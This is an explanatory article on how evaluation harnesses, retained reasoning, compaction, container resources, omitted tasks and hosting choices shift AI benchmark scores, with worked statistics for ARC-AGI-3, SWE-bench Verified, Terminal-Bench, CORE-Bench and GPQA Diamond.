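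An early experiment supported this concern. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all of the public games, including those the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses help in some games but not others, so a high score with one would not be evidence of general ability. The 97.1% score also showed that models could read the grids and send valid moves through an API, which ruled out an inability to do either as the explanation for scores near zero.

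ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short system prompt and no tools. The human testers similarly started without training, strategy advice or software. The technical report describes the models' setup as testing without a harness, but the program that sent the grids, stored the history and determined what to drop when the history grew too long was also a harness.

The Duke harness also fits OpenAI's later argument. Its main purpose was to help the model remember, by letting it write Python code to search its past moves. ARC Prize warned in the technical report that a simple rolling window of recent grids quickly fills the space a model has for text, but OpenAI found that ARC Prize's own harness used such a window.

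### What the harness kept between moves

According to OpenAI, whose engineers examined the harness in July 2026, a turn worked like this:

1. The harness sent the model the system prompt, the record of earlier moves and the current grid.
2. The model reasoned in private and then wrote a visible reply that ended with an action.
3. The harness carried out the action and added the reply and the new grid to the record.
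4. It discarded the private reasoning.
5. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages.

At the next turn, the model could see its recent moves and any notes it had written in its replies, but not the plans and ideas behind the moves. It had to work out the game again from this record before every action.

The 175,000-character limit leaves room for few moves. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 grids, and fewer moves than that if some moves return several grids to show an animation. On the sixth level of one public game, people need about 50 actions, so by the time a model as efficient as a person reached the end of the level, the record would no longer include the start. Anything the model had learned on the first level would have dropped out much earlier, unless the model kept copying it from one reply to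 the next.

Whether a model wrote such notes depended on how it replied by default. The original system prompt contained only a hint: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Most models wrote out their reasoning in their replies, so they had notes to refer to later. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Google replied with only the action, such as "ACTION1". The harness also discarded their private reasoning, so none of their reasoning carried over to the next turn.

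In June ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite notes. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable, though most of the early scores were too close to zero to rank the models.

### Reasoning that only the lab can read

A tester could prevent the loss by saving the model's reasoning and sending it back with the next grid. This works with open-weight models, but the leading closed models usually return only a summary of their reasoning, an encrypted copy or nothing. When ARC Prize analysed GPT-5.5 in May 2026, its default test returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize had to run the model again in a special mode that encouraged it to describe its thinking (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

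Labs hide the full text of a model's reasoning partly because a competitor could use it to train a rival model. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage, user experience, and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. For monitoring, OpenAI wanted the model to reason freely, without training it to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result.

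Only the lab's own interface can preserve the model's reasoning between moves. With OpenAI's Responses API, the tester sends the previous response's ID along with the new grid, and OpenAI's servers add the earlier reasoning back to the model's context without showing it to the tester. A harness that sends the same plain messages to every lab can't do this, because an OpenAI response ID doesn't work on Anthropic's or Google's servers.

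Compaction depends less on the lab, because any harness can ask a model to summarise the conversation. But OpenAI trains its models to work with its own version, which is another setting in the Responses API.

### OpenAI's test of two settings

In July 2026, five days after Claude Opus 5 set its record of 30.2%, OpenAI published an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. For this test on the 25 public games, OpenAI rebuilt the harness on the Responses API, kept the model's reasoning between moves, and compacted old messages instead of dropping them.

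Sol's score at maximum reasoning effort rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI says Sol needed fewer tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and 25 games are a small sample, but the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the model scored either 0% or 100% on every game, which would make the scores noisiest, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores of this size would be about 12 points, less than half of the 25-point gain. OpenAI published a score only for both settings together, so the effect of each is unknown. It also set its memory limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, a difference it considers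 minor because its models read each grid cell as about one token.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores came from different harnesses and different sets of games, with Opus 5 tested on the Semi-Private set. In the same official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private games. Readers cannot correct for the difference in difficulty because ARC Prize originally described the public games as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the Semi-Private set.

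ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he distinguished harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from general API settings, which he considered acceptable because a lab offers them to every customer and did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when labs have different settings, but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

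There was also a dispute, which The Decoder left unresolved, about whether the official comparison had been equal. ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If Opus 5 kept some of its reasoning between moves while Sol lost all of it, part of the gap between 30.2% and 7.8% came from the interface.

### Astra with and without OpenAI's features

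ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private games at six levels of reasoning effort, with one run per level in each harness. In the Standard harness, which all labs share, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness retains the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
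|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 points, and by 54 on average. The best and worst effort levels were 45 points apart in the Standard harness but only 3 points apart in the Provider Adapter, where every result was close to the maximum score. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than it did without them at maximum effort.

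If Astra does no private reasoning at the setting "none", the Provider Adapter has no reasoning to retain, so most of the 61.5-point gain in the bottom row must come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Retained reasoning may contribute more at higher settings.

In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, contrary to what one would expect. Perhaps the model writes more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps, when it cannot reason in private. ARC Prize does not explain the result, and some of the difference could be luck because each level was run only once.

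The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. A model that retains information about the game needs fewer moves and less reasoning before each one. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. These are about a third of the 480 combinations in the public and Semi-Private sets, and probably the easier ones, so the savings may differ on harder games. Each of the twelve runs in the table cost more than the $10,000 ARC Prize normally allows per run.

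At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to complete the games. It now thinks that once a frontier model understands the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

The score in OpenAI's announcement rose between draft and publication, apparently because OpenAI replaced its result at maximum effort with the best of the six scores. In the table, the draft figure matches the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort, and the published figure is close to the score at high effort. The change made little difference, since the six scores average 98.3%.

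### The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%

In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had scored in the Standard harness, without retained reasoning or compaction. These reports therefore credited Astra with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

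The Next Web made this mistake in its launch coverage and corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The correction gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, and said that a second article, which described Astra as reaching human parity, had made the same mistake. Some outlets avoided the problem from the start. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, put the lower score first and explained where the higher one came from.

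The gap between 7.8% and 99.9% is 92 points, but it shrinks to 55 when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 points come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter.

A second like-for-like comparison would give both models OpenAI's features, but ARC Prize has not published a score for Sol with those features. If they had tripled Sol's score on the Semi-Private games, as they did on the public ones, it would have reached about 22%. Astra would then lead by more than 75 points, a wider margin than in the Standard harness. Astra is clearly much better than Sol at these games under either set of conditions, but neither supports the reported size of the improvement.

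Readers can still easily repeat the mistake. ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label each result with the harness used, but its general results page gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, with no label. GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% appear in the same column.

### Arguments for each harness

The main argument for a shared harness is that it makes the cause of a difference in scores easier to identify. If two models receive the same prompt, messages and memory limit, neither benefits from better software on the tester's side. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down.

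A lab's own features are harder to inspect. ARC Prize cannot see what OpenAI preserves between requests, so it has to trust that the hidden state contains only reasoning from the current game. The Standard harness also requires some trust because, according to the technical report, a model could use tools behind its API without the tester knowing.

But the same harness does not suit every model equally well. OpenAI trains its models to reason in private, with that reasoning still available at the next step. A model that habitually explains its reasoning in its replies loses much less when a harness discards private reasoning. The Standard score therefore measures both how well a model learns a new game and how well it writes notes about it.

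Astra is good at writing notes. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact shorthand for each game. For example, it used a single line to record the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. Models that cannot do this may understand a game just as well for one move and then lose track of it. Note-taking is a useful skill that a benchmark can reasonably include, but it would be a mistake to interpret the score as a pure measure of reasoning.

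The comparison with people is another reason to retain reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and AI by the same procedure as far as possible. Its human testers remembered their thinking from before their last move, but the original harness did not let the models keep theirs. A model that keeps its reasoning is closer to the position of the human testers, even if its memory is far more exact.

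ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that lets the model write and run code. For the maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no tools, so ARC Prize treats such results as the performance of the model and its tools together and does not compare them with its human tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games show how much Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom harnesses matters in practice. Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's general settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it scored 95.35% in Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research and its university partners. Schema makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program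 against what happens, and use it to plan moves, which amounts to giving the model a method for the benchmark. Reruns also raised the 95.35% score, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

Retained reasoning and compaction contain no such method. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in its programming agent Codex, and any developer can switch them on. For developers building an agent with Astra, the Provider Adapter result is the better guide, since few would choose to discard the model's reasoning after every step. Coding benchmark results also depend heavily on the harness.

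OpenAI also recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with these settings. This is good advice for choosing among OpenAI's own models, but in comparisons between labs it replaces one source of unfairness with another. Each company designs its own way of retaining reasoning and compacting text, and some may offer neither. A lab could also tune a supposedly general feature on puzzle games once it knows that the feature raises its ranking. Under OpenAI's own testing guide, results from such comparisons should be labelled as comparisons of systems.

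ARC Prize decided in September to publish the results from both harnesses. This is the most useful approach because readers can see whether a lab leads by a clear margin in both or whether its lead depends on which harness is used.

### Other models tested both ways

By December 2026, several newer models had results in both harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that ARC Prize released on December 4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, and the Standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, which must be the Provider Adapter score if the Standard score is 81.2%.

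| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Anthropic's model leads in the Standard harness and OpenAI's leads in the Provider Adapter, much like the invented models Alder and Birch. Fable 5.2's score also drops the least without its maker's features. This would fit a model that puts more of its thinking into visible notes, as earlier Claude models did, but ARC Prize has not published an analysis to confirm it.

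The reversal at the top is weaker evidence than it looks. With 55 games and one run each, the standard error of the 10.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness could be as large as 8 points. It is probably smaller because both models played the same games, but only a game-by-game comparison could show how much smaller. In the Provider Adapter, the two models are 2.3 points apart, and both are so close to the maximum score that there is little room left to distinguish them. Gemini 4 Argon's 31-point deficit to Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness is too large to be luck, but it almost disappears in the Provider Adapter.

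The Standard harness therefore still distinguishes between leading models, while the Provider Adapter no longer does. This is a practical reason to keep the Standard harness, even if the Provider Adapter is closer to real use.

For most other models, the results page still gives a single score without a harness label. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4%, which is level with GPT-6.2 Astra if it is a Standard score but almost 28 points behind if it comes from the Provider Adapter.

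## Coding tests, agent software and machine resources

In coding tests, as in puzzle games, the harness can change a model's score. The machine also matters, because the agent installs software and runs programs during the test. Anthropic raised a Claude model's score on one coding benchmark by 6 points by changing only the computing resources available to the agent.

### How the tests decide what counts as solved

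SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, most of them bug fixes. The agent receives a problem report and the project's code from before the fix. It edits the code inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. Two sets of tests then check the result (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Tests that failed because of the bug should now pass, and tests that passed before should still pass. The agent can't see these tests, and it solves the task only if all of them pass.

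About 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee good code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written patches, and the maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, released in November 2025, has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as compiling a large program or fitting a statistical model. According to Snorkel AI, each task has its own container, a human-written solution, and tests that check the final state of the container. The agent can therefore reach that state by any method. When Merrill and colleagues (2026) published the benchmark, frontier models scored below 65%.

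### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter an older benchmark, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some tests require a specific function name that isn't in the problem report. OpenAI also found contamination in models from three labs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the problem and the exact fix.

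Scores still kept rising. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranks Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% as of September 2026. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. The audit may have been too strict, or newer models may be better at guessing what the hidden tests require. But a model that remembers the original fix would also pass, so the top scores are poor evidence of programming ability.

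OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Terminal-Bench's developers have updated the benchmark several times since version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* explains that version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had allowed too little time or memory for valid solutions. Version 2.1 is now nearly saturated too, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 87.4%. Version 3.0 introduced a new set of 74 harder tasks, on which the best models scored about 34%. Version 4.0 followed in late August 2026.

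Readers can easily mix up these versions. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70.0% on version 2.0, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. In that harness on version 2.1, they scored 78.2% and 74.6%, according to Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard. GPT-5.5 leads by 3 to 4 points on either version, but comparing its version 2.1 score with Opus 4.8's version 2.0 score would make the lead look like 8 points.

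### How much the harness changes SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test and finds that it affects weaker models most.

Earlier gaps were sometimes larger. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for a 2025 version of its R1 model in a harness called Agentless, but Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools. Brand and Denain note that some models often called the tools in Epoch AI's harness incorrectly, which made the whole attempt fail. Some harnesses also generate several solutions and submit the most promising one, so part of their advantage may come from extra attempts.

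On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, containers and token limits together, then retested important models. Scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and the default chart now leaves out all earlier results, which are no longer comparable.

In the current harness, the agent can run commands and edit files with two tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. The agent has no network access, and Epoch AI removes the project's later history so the agent can't find the human fix there.

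Even when a tester uses the same harness for every model, its settings can differ between models. In July 2026 Scale Labs raised the step limit in its shared harness for *SWE Atlas*, another coding benchmark, from 250 to 500, but only for newer models.

### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processors

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own cluster, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the difference in scores to how strictly the two systems enforced the recommendations.

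A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit. If it exceeds the limit, the system kills it and the attempt ends. Anthropic had set both values to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a container even if the agent was close to a solution. The company that hosted the official runs allowed containers to exceed the recommendation temporarily.

Anthropic then tested the same Claude model in the same harness at six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The table shows the three settings that matter most.

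| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score rose by less because most agents in the crashed containers had not been on track to reach a correct solution. Chance alone would produce a change in score this large about 40% of the time.

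Beyond three times the recommended resources, the tasks became easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, more than half of this gain would have to come from attempts that had not been crashing. With more memory, agents could install large software packages or run demanding programs that had not fitted before.

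For example, one task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science, which use up the memory under a strict limit before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A strict limit favours the second approach, and a generous limit lets both succeed. Neither limit is obviously right, since programmers work on both small and large machines.

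The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test models from other labs. It is therefore unclear how much changing the resources would alter the ranking of labs if every model got the same machine.

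Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it did not measure this. A lab can reserve hardware for its own tests, but an outside tester usually shares the API with other customers. Slow responses matter most when a task has a short time limit.

### A lead of 2 points on 500 tasks

Suppose two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, score 80% and 78% on 500 coding tasks. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference, so the 95% interval for Alder's lead runs from −3 to 7 points. A task-by-task comparison would typically narrow this to about −1.6 to 5.6 points. Both intervals include zero, so the result would not establish that Alder is better, even if both models ran on identical machines.

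Suppose Alder's tester allowed five times as much memory as Birch's. If memory matters as much as it did in Anthropic's SWE-bench experiment, it accounts for 1.5 points of Alder's 2-point lead, and the interval for the remaining lead runs from −4.6 to 5.5 points. If the tasks needed as much memory as Terminal-Bench's, and Alder's tester set no limit while Birch's strictly enforced one, the difference could add 6 points to Alder's score. Birch would then be 4 points ahead on equal machines.

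Anthropic advises readers to doubt score gaps below 3 points until they know the test conditions were documented and matched. It reasons that ordinary confidence intervals already span 1 to 2 points and that moderate differences in machine resources add almost 2 more. But for scores near 80% on 500 tasks, 1 to 2 points is only about one standard error. Chance can easily separate two such scores by up to 5 points, or 3.5 in a task-by-task comparison. If the machines may also differ as they did in the SWE-bench experiment, those figures rise to about 6.5 and 5.

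Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so two models scoring near 80% in single runs would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Official runs repeat each task five times, but the small number of tasks still limits their precision.

Near the maximum score, however, a 3-point gap is enough to be statistically significant, because scores vary less by chance. The gap between scores of 97% and 95% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a gap of about 2.4 points would be significant. The top seven models on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified ranking are within 2 points of each other, and Vals AI ran all of them in the same harness. Anthropic's advice is therefore useful as a warning about small gaps, but a 4-point gap is not necessarily real.

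Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its memory, processor and time limits using the method from Anthropic's experiment. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely reach. Anthropic, OpenAI and two other AI companies helped pay for the leaderboard runs. The calibration is public, so competitors can check whether the limits favour Claude.

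### The 23 problems OpenAI left out

OpenAI disclosed in a launch footnote that it tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because the other 23 did not run on its systems. It reported scores of 69.1% for o3 and 68.1% for o4-mini. The effect of the omission depends on how many of the 23 problems each model would have solved.

| o3's success on the 23 missing problems | Score on all 500 |
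|---|---|
| None solved | 65.9% |
| Half solved | 68.2% |
| Same rate as on the others | 69.1% |
| All solved | 70.5% |

The omission could therefore have raised o3's score by up to 3.2 points or lowered it by up to 1.4. The true effect was probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for similar technical reasons and calculated that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points. At least one model had solved 11 of those 16, so most were solvable. The 23 problems OpenAI left out may be different ones, but they would have to be unusually hard or easy to change o3's score much.

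The missing problems matter little when comparing o3 with o4-mini because OpenAI left out the same ones for both. o4-mini would have to solve five more of the 23 missing problems than o3 to overtake it. The comparison with Anthropic is less exact because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran on 489 problems. Later Anthropic models ran on all 500.

The context limit, also given in OpenAI's footnote, probably mattered more. OpenAI set it at 256,000 tokens, which raised o4-mini's score by about 3% and changed o3's by less than 1%. With a smaller limit, o3 might have led by about 4 points instead of 1.

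### One simple harness or each lab's own product

Vals AI runs most models in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line, so the model chooses how to search and edit code, and no lab benefits from better software. However, many customers use Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex. Labs can train their models to work well with these products, and a simple harness may leave out features a model relies on, such as the retained reasoning that helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

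The Terminal-Bench team ran several models both in Terminus 2, its simple shared harness, and in their makers' products. These are its scores on version 2.1:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Maker's product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% | −8.1 |

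Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5.5 in the shared harness and slightly lower when each model uses its maker's product, though both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse in Google's Gemini CLI than in the shared harness, so a model does not always score best in its maker's product.

On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI got higher scores with a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, than with Claude Code or Codex. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. But the models also did less work in Claude Code and Codex. Opus 4.8 spent about two minutes and $0.67 on an average task in Claude Code, compared with over nine minutes and $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI warns that some products set or adjust the reasoning effort in ways a tester cannot correct. The difference in scores may therefore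 come from the amount of thinking rather than the quality of the software.

A larger reversal appears on SWE-bench Pro. In the labs' own reports, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran both models in the same harness, Terminus 2. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports the results as 56.7% for Claude and 50.5% for GPT-5.4. On 731 tasks, Claude's 6.2-point lead is larger than chance would usually produce, but GPT-5.4's 4.3-point lead is not. CAIS also tested GPT-5.4 in Codex and got 54.7%, so the harness explains more than half of the difference between CAIS's first result and OpenAI's figure.

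Princeton University researchers built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) around shared harnesses, assuming that a harness would work about equally well with different models. They came to doubt this in December 2025. On CORE-Bench, where an agent reproduces the results of scientific papers from their code and data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in HAL's shared harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

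The team then corrected errors in the benchmark, replaced some tasks and compared the harnesses again. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report these scores on the 39 tasks of the new version:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Maker's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

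In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 49 points. GPT-5.4 is one task ahead when both models run in OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with models from many labs, and also when each runs in its own maker's product. Reasoning settings differed in some of these runs, but GPT-5.4 used medium effort in both CORE-Agent and Codex, and its scores still differed by 44 points.

The agents' logs help explain this gap. GPT-5.4 read 56% of its answers off a chart in CORE-Agent but only 1% in Codex, where it nearly always worked from the program's output. Reading a chart usually worked if the original code had run properly, but only about half the time if the agent had abandoned that code. CORE-Agent also led models to rewrite broken programs more often, and rewriting succeeded less often than repairing the specific fault. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness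 cannot be cleanly separated.

Third-party harnesses can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A test with only 50 tasks is unlikely to detect differences in success rate smaller than 8 points.

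A shared harness is still the better starting point for comparing labs, if the tester checks that it does not severely limit one of the models. GPT-5.4's score in CORE-Agent would have failed that check. The makers' products are a better guide for customers, but the tester should report time and cost, since a product may save money by having the model reason less. Running every leading model both ways is expensive, and Princeton University's *HAL*, which gets API credits from OpenAI and Google, reports that it has stopped adding new models.

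Some models in these comparisons run in another lab's software. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, but GLM 5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, also ran in Claude Code. GLM 5.2 scored 5.1%, and some of its deficit may come from using software that Anthropic designed for Anthropic's own models.

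## Open-weight models run by different hosting companies

GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, so testers choose the company that runs it as well as the harness, and scores can vary widely between hosts. In an experiment by Epoch AI, an earlier version, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond at some hosts and below 40% at others. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest American models are closed, so a badly chosen host can make a Chinese model look further behind the American models than it is.

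### What a host can change

A host can save memory by storing a model's parameters, which are numbers, less precisely. This is called quantisation. The 235 billion parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B take up 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 235 gigabytes at 8 bits. But one common 8-bit format has only eight values from 1 up to 2, spaced 0.125 apart, so it rounds 1.2 to 1.25, whereas a 16-bit format stores 1.2002. Hosts reduce these errors by rescaling groups of parameters before rounding. The remaining errors are small, but they can change a word early in a long chain of reasoning, which can lead to a different answer.

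The host also has to convert each conversation into the text format the model learned in training, which uses special markers to show where a message begins and which tools are available. A file called the chat template contains the conversion rules. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an article from the vLLM project, which develops software for running models, describes an attempt to reproduce the tool use of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It advises users to get copies of the model with an updated template. A host that downloaded Kimi K2 before the update could therefore run the correct parameters with an outdated template.

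Settings can also distort scores. Users reported strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, and Moonshot AI traced many of them to the settings that control how the model picks its next word, according to the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. For this model, Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely words, but other hosts can still use different values.

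### Epoch AI's comparison of hosts

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B at three levels of reasoning effort, along with GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. It kept everything except the host the same. It averaged four runs of GPQA Diamond for each host, fewer than usual because of the cost. If a request still failed after three retries, it counted the question as wrong.

Scores varied between hosts for every model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the chart for GLM-4.6 on 15 hosts. Together and Fireworks scored around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%. Even a single run on 198 questions has a standard error of at most 3.6 points, so chance cannot explain a gap of 40 points.

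Epoch AI found several faults behind the differences. Some occurred on connections through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts through one interface.

| Fault | Where Epoch AI saw it | What the tester receives |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests for the host's limit | Six hosts, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | An error message |
| Answers that stop early for no clear reason | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter | An empty or incomplete answer |
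| Output limit lower than advertised | SiliconFlow and Cerebras, among others | An incomplete answer |
| Reasoning effort not passed on | gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter | A complete answer with the wrong amount of reasoning |

Fireworks did well through its own API but returned errors and incomplete answers through OpenRouter, so the fault was probably in the connection and not in Fireworks' copy of the model.

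Counting errors as wrong answers made the spread much larger. If GLM-4.6 would have answered 80% of the questions correctly at every host, a score of 40% means that half of its answers were missing or unusable. For its public rankings, Epoch AI instead removes nearly all errors before it reports a score, so the worst of these results would not appear there.

Repeating requests helps only if the tester notices the failure. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss returned complete answers, and testers noticed the problem because its scores were the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester who ran only high effort would probably have published a score that was too low. Epoch AI also excluded some hosts in advance because they did not allow the more than 32,000 tokens that gpt-oss needs for some GPQA Diamond questions.

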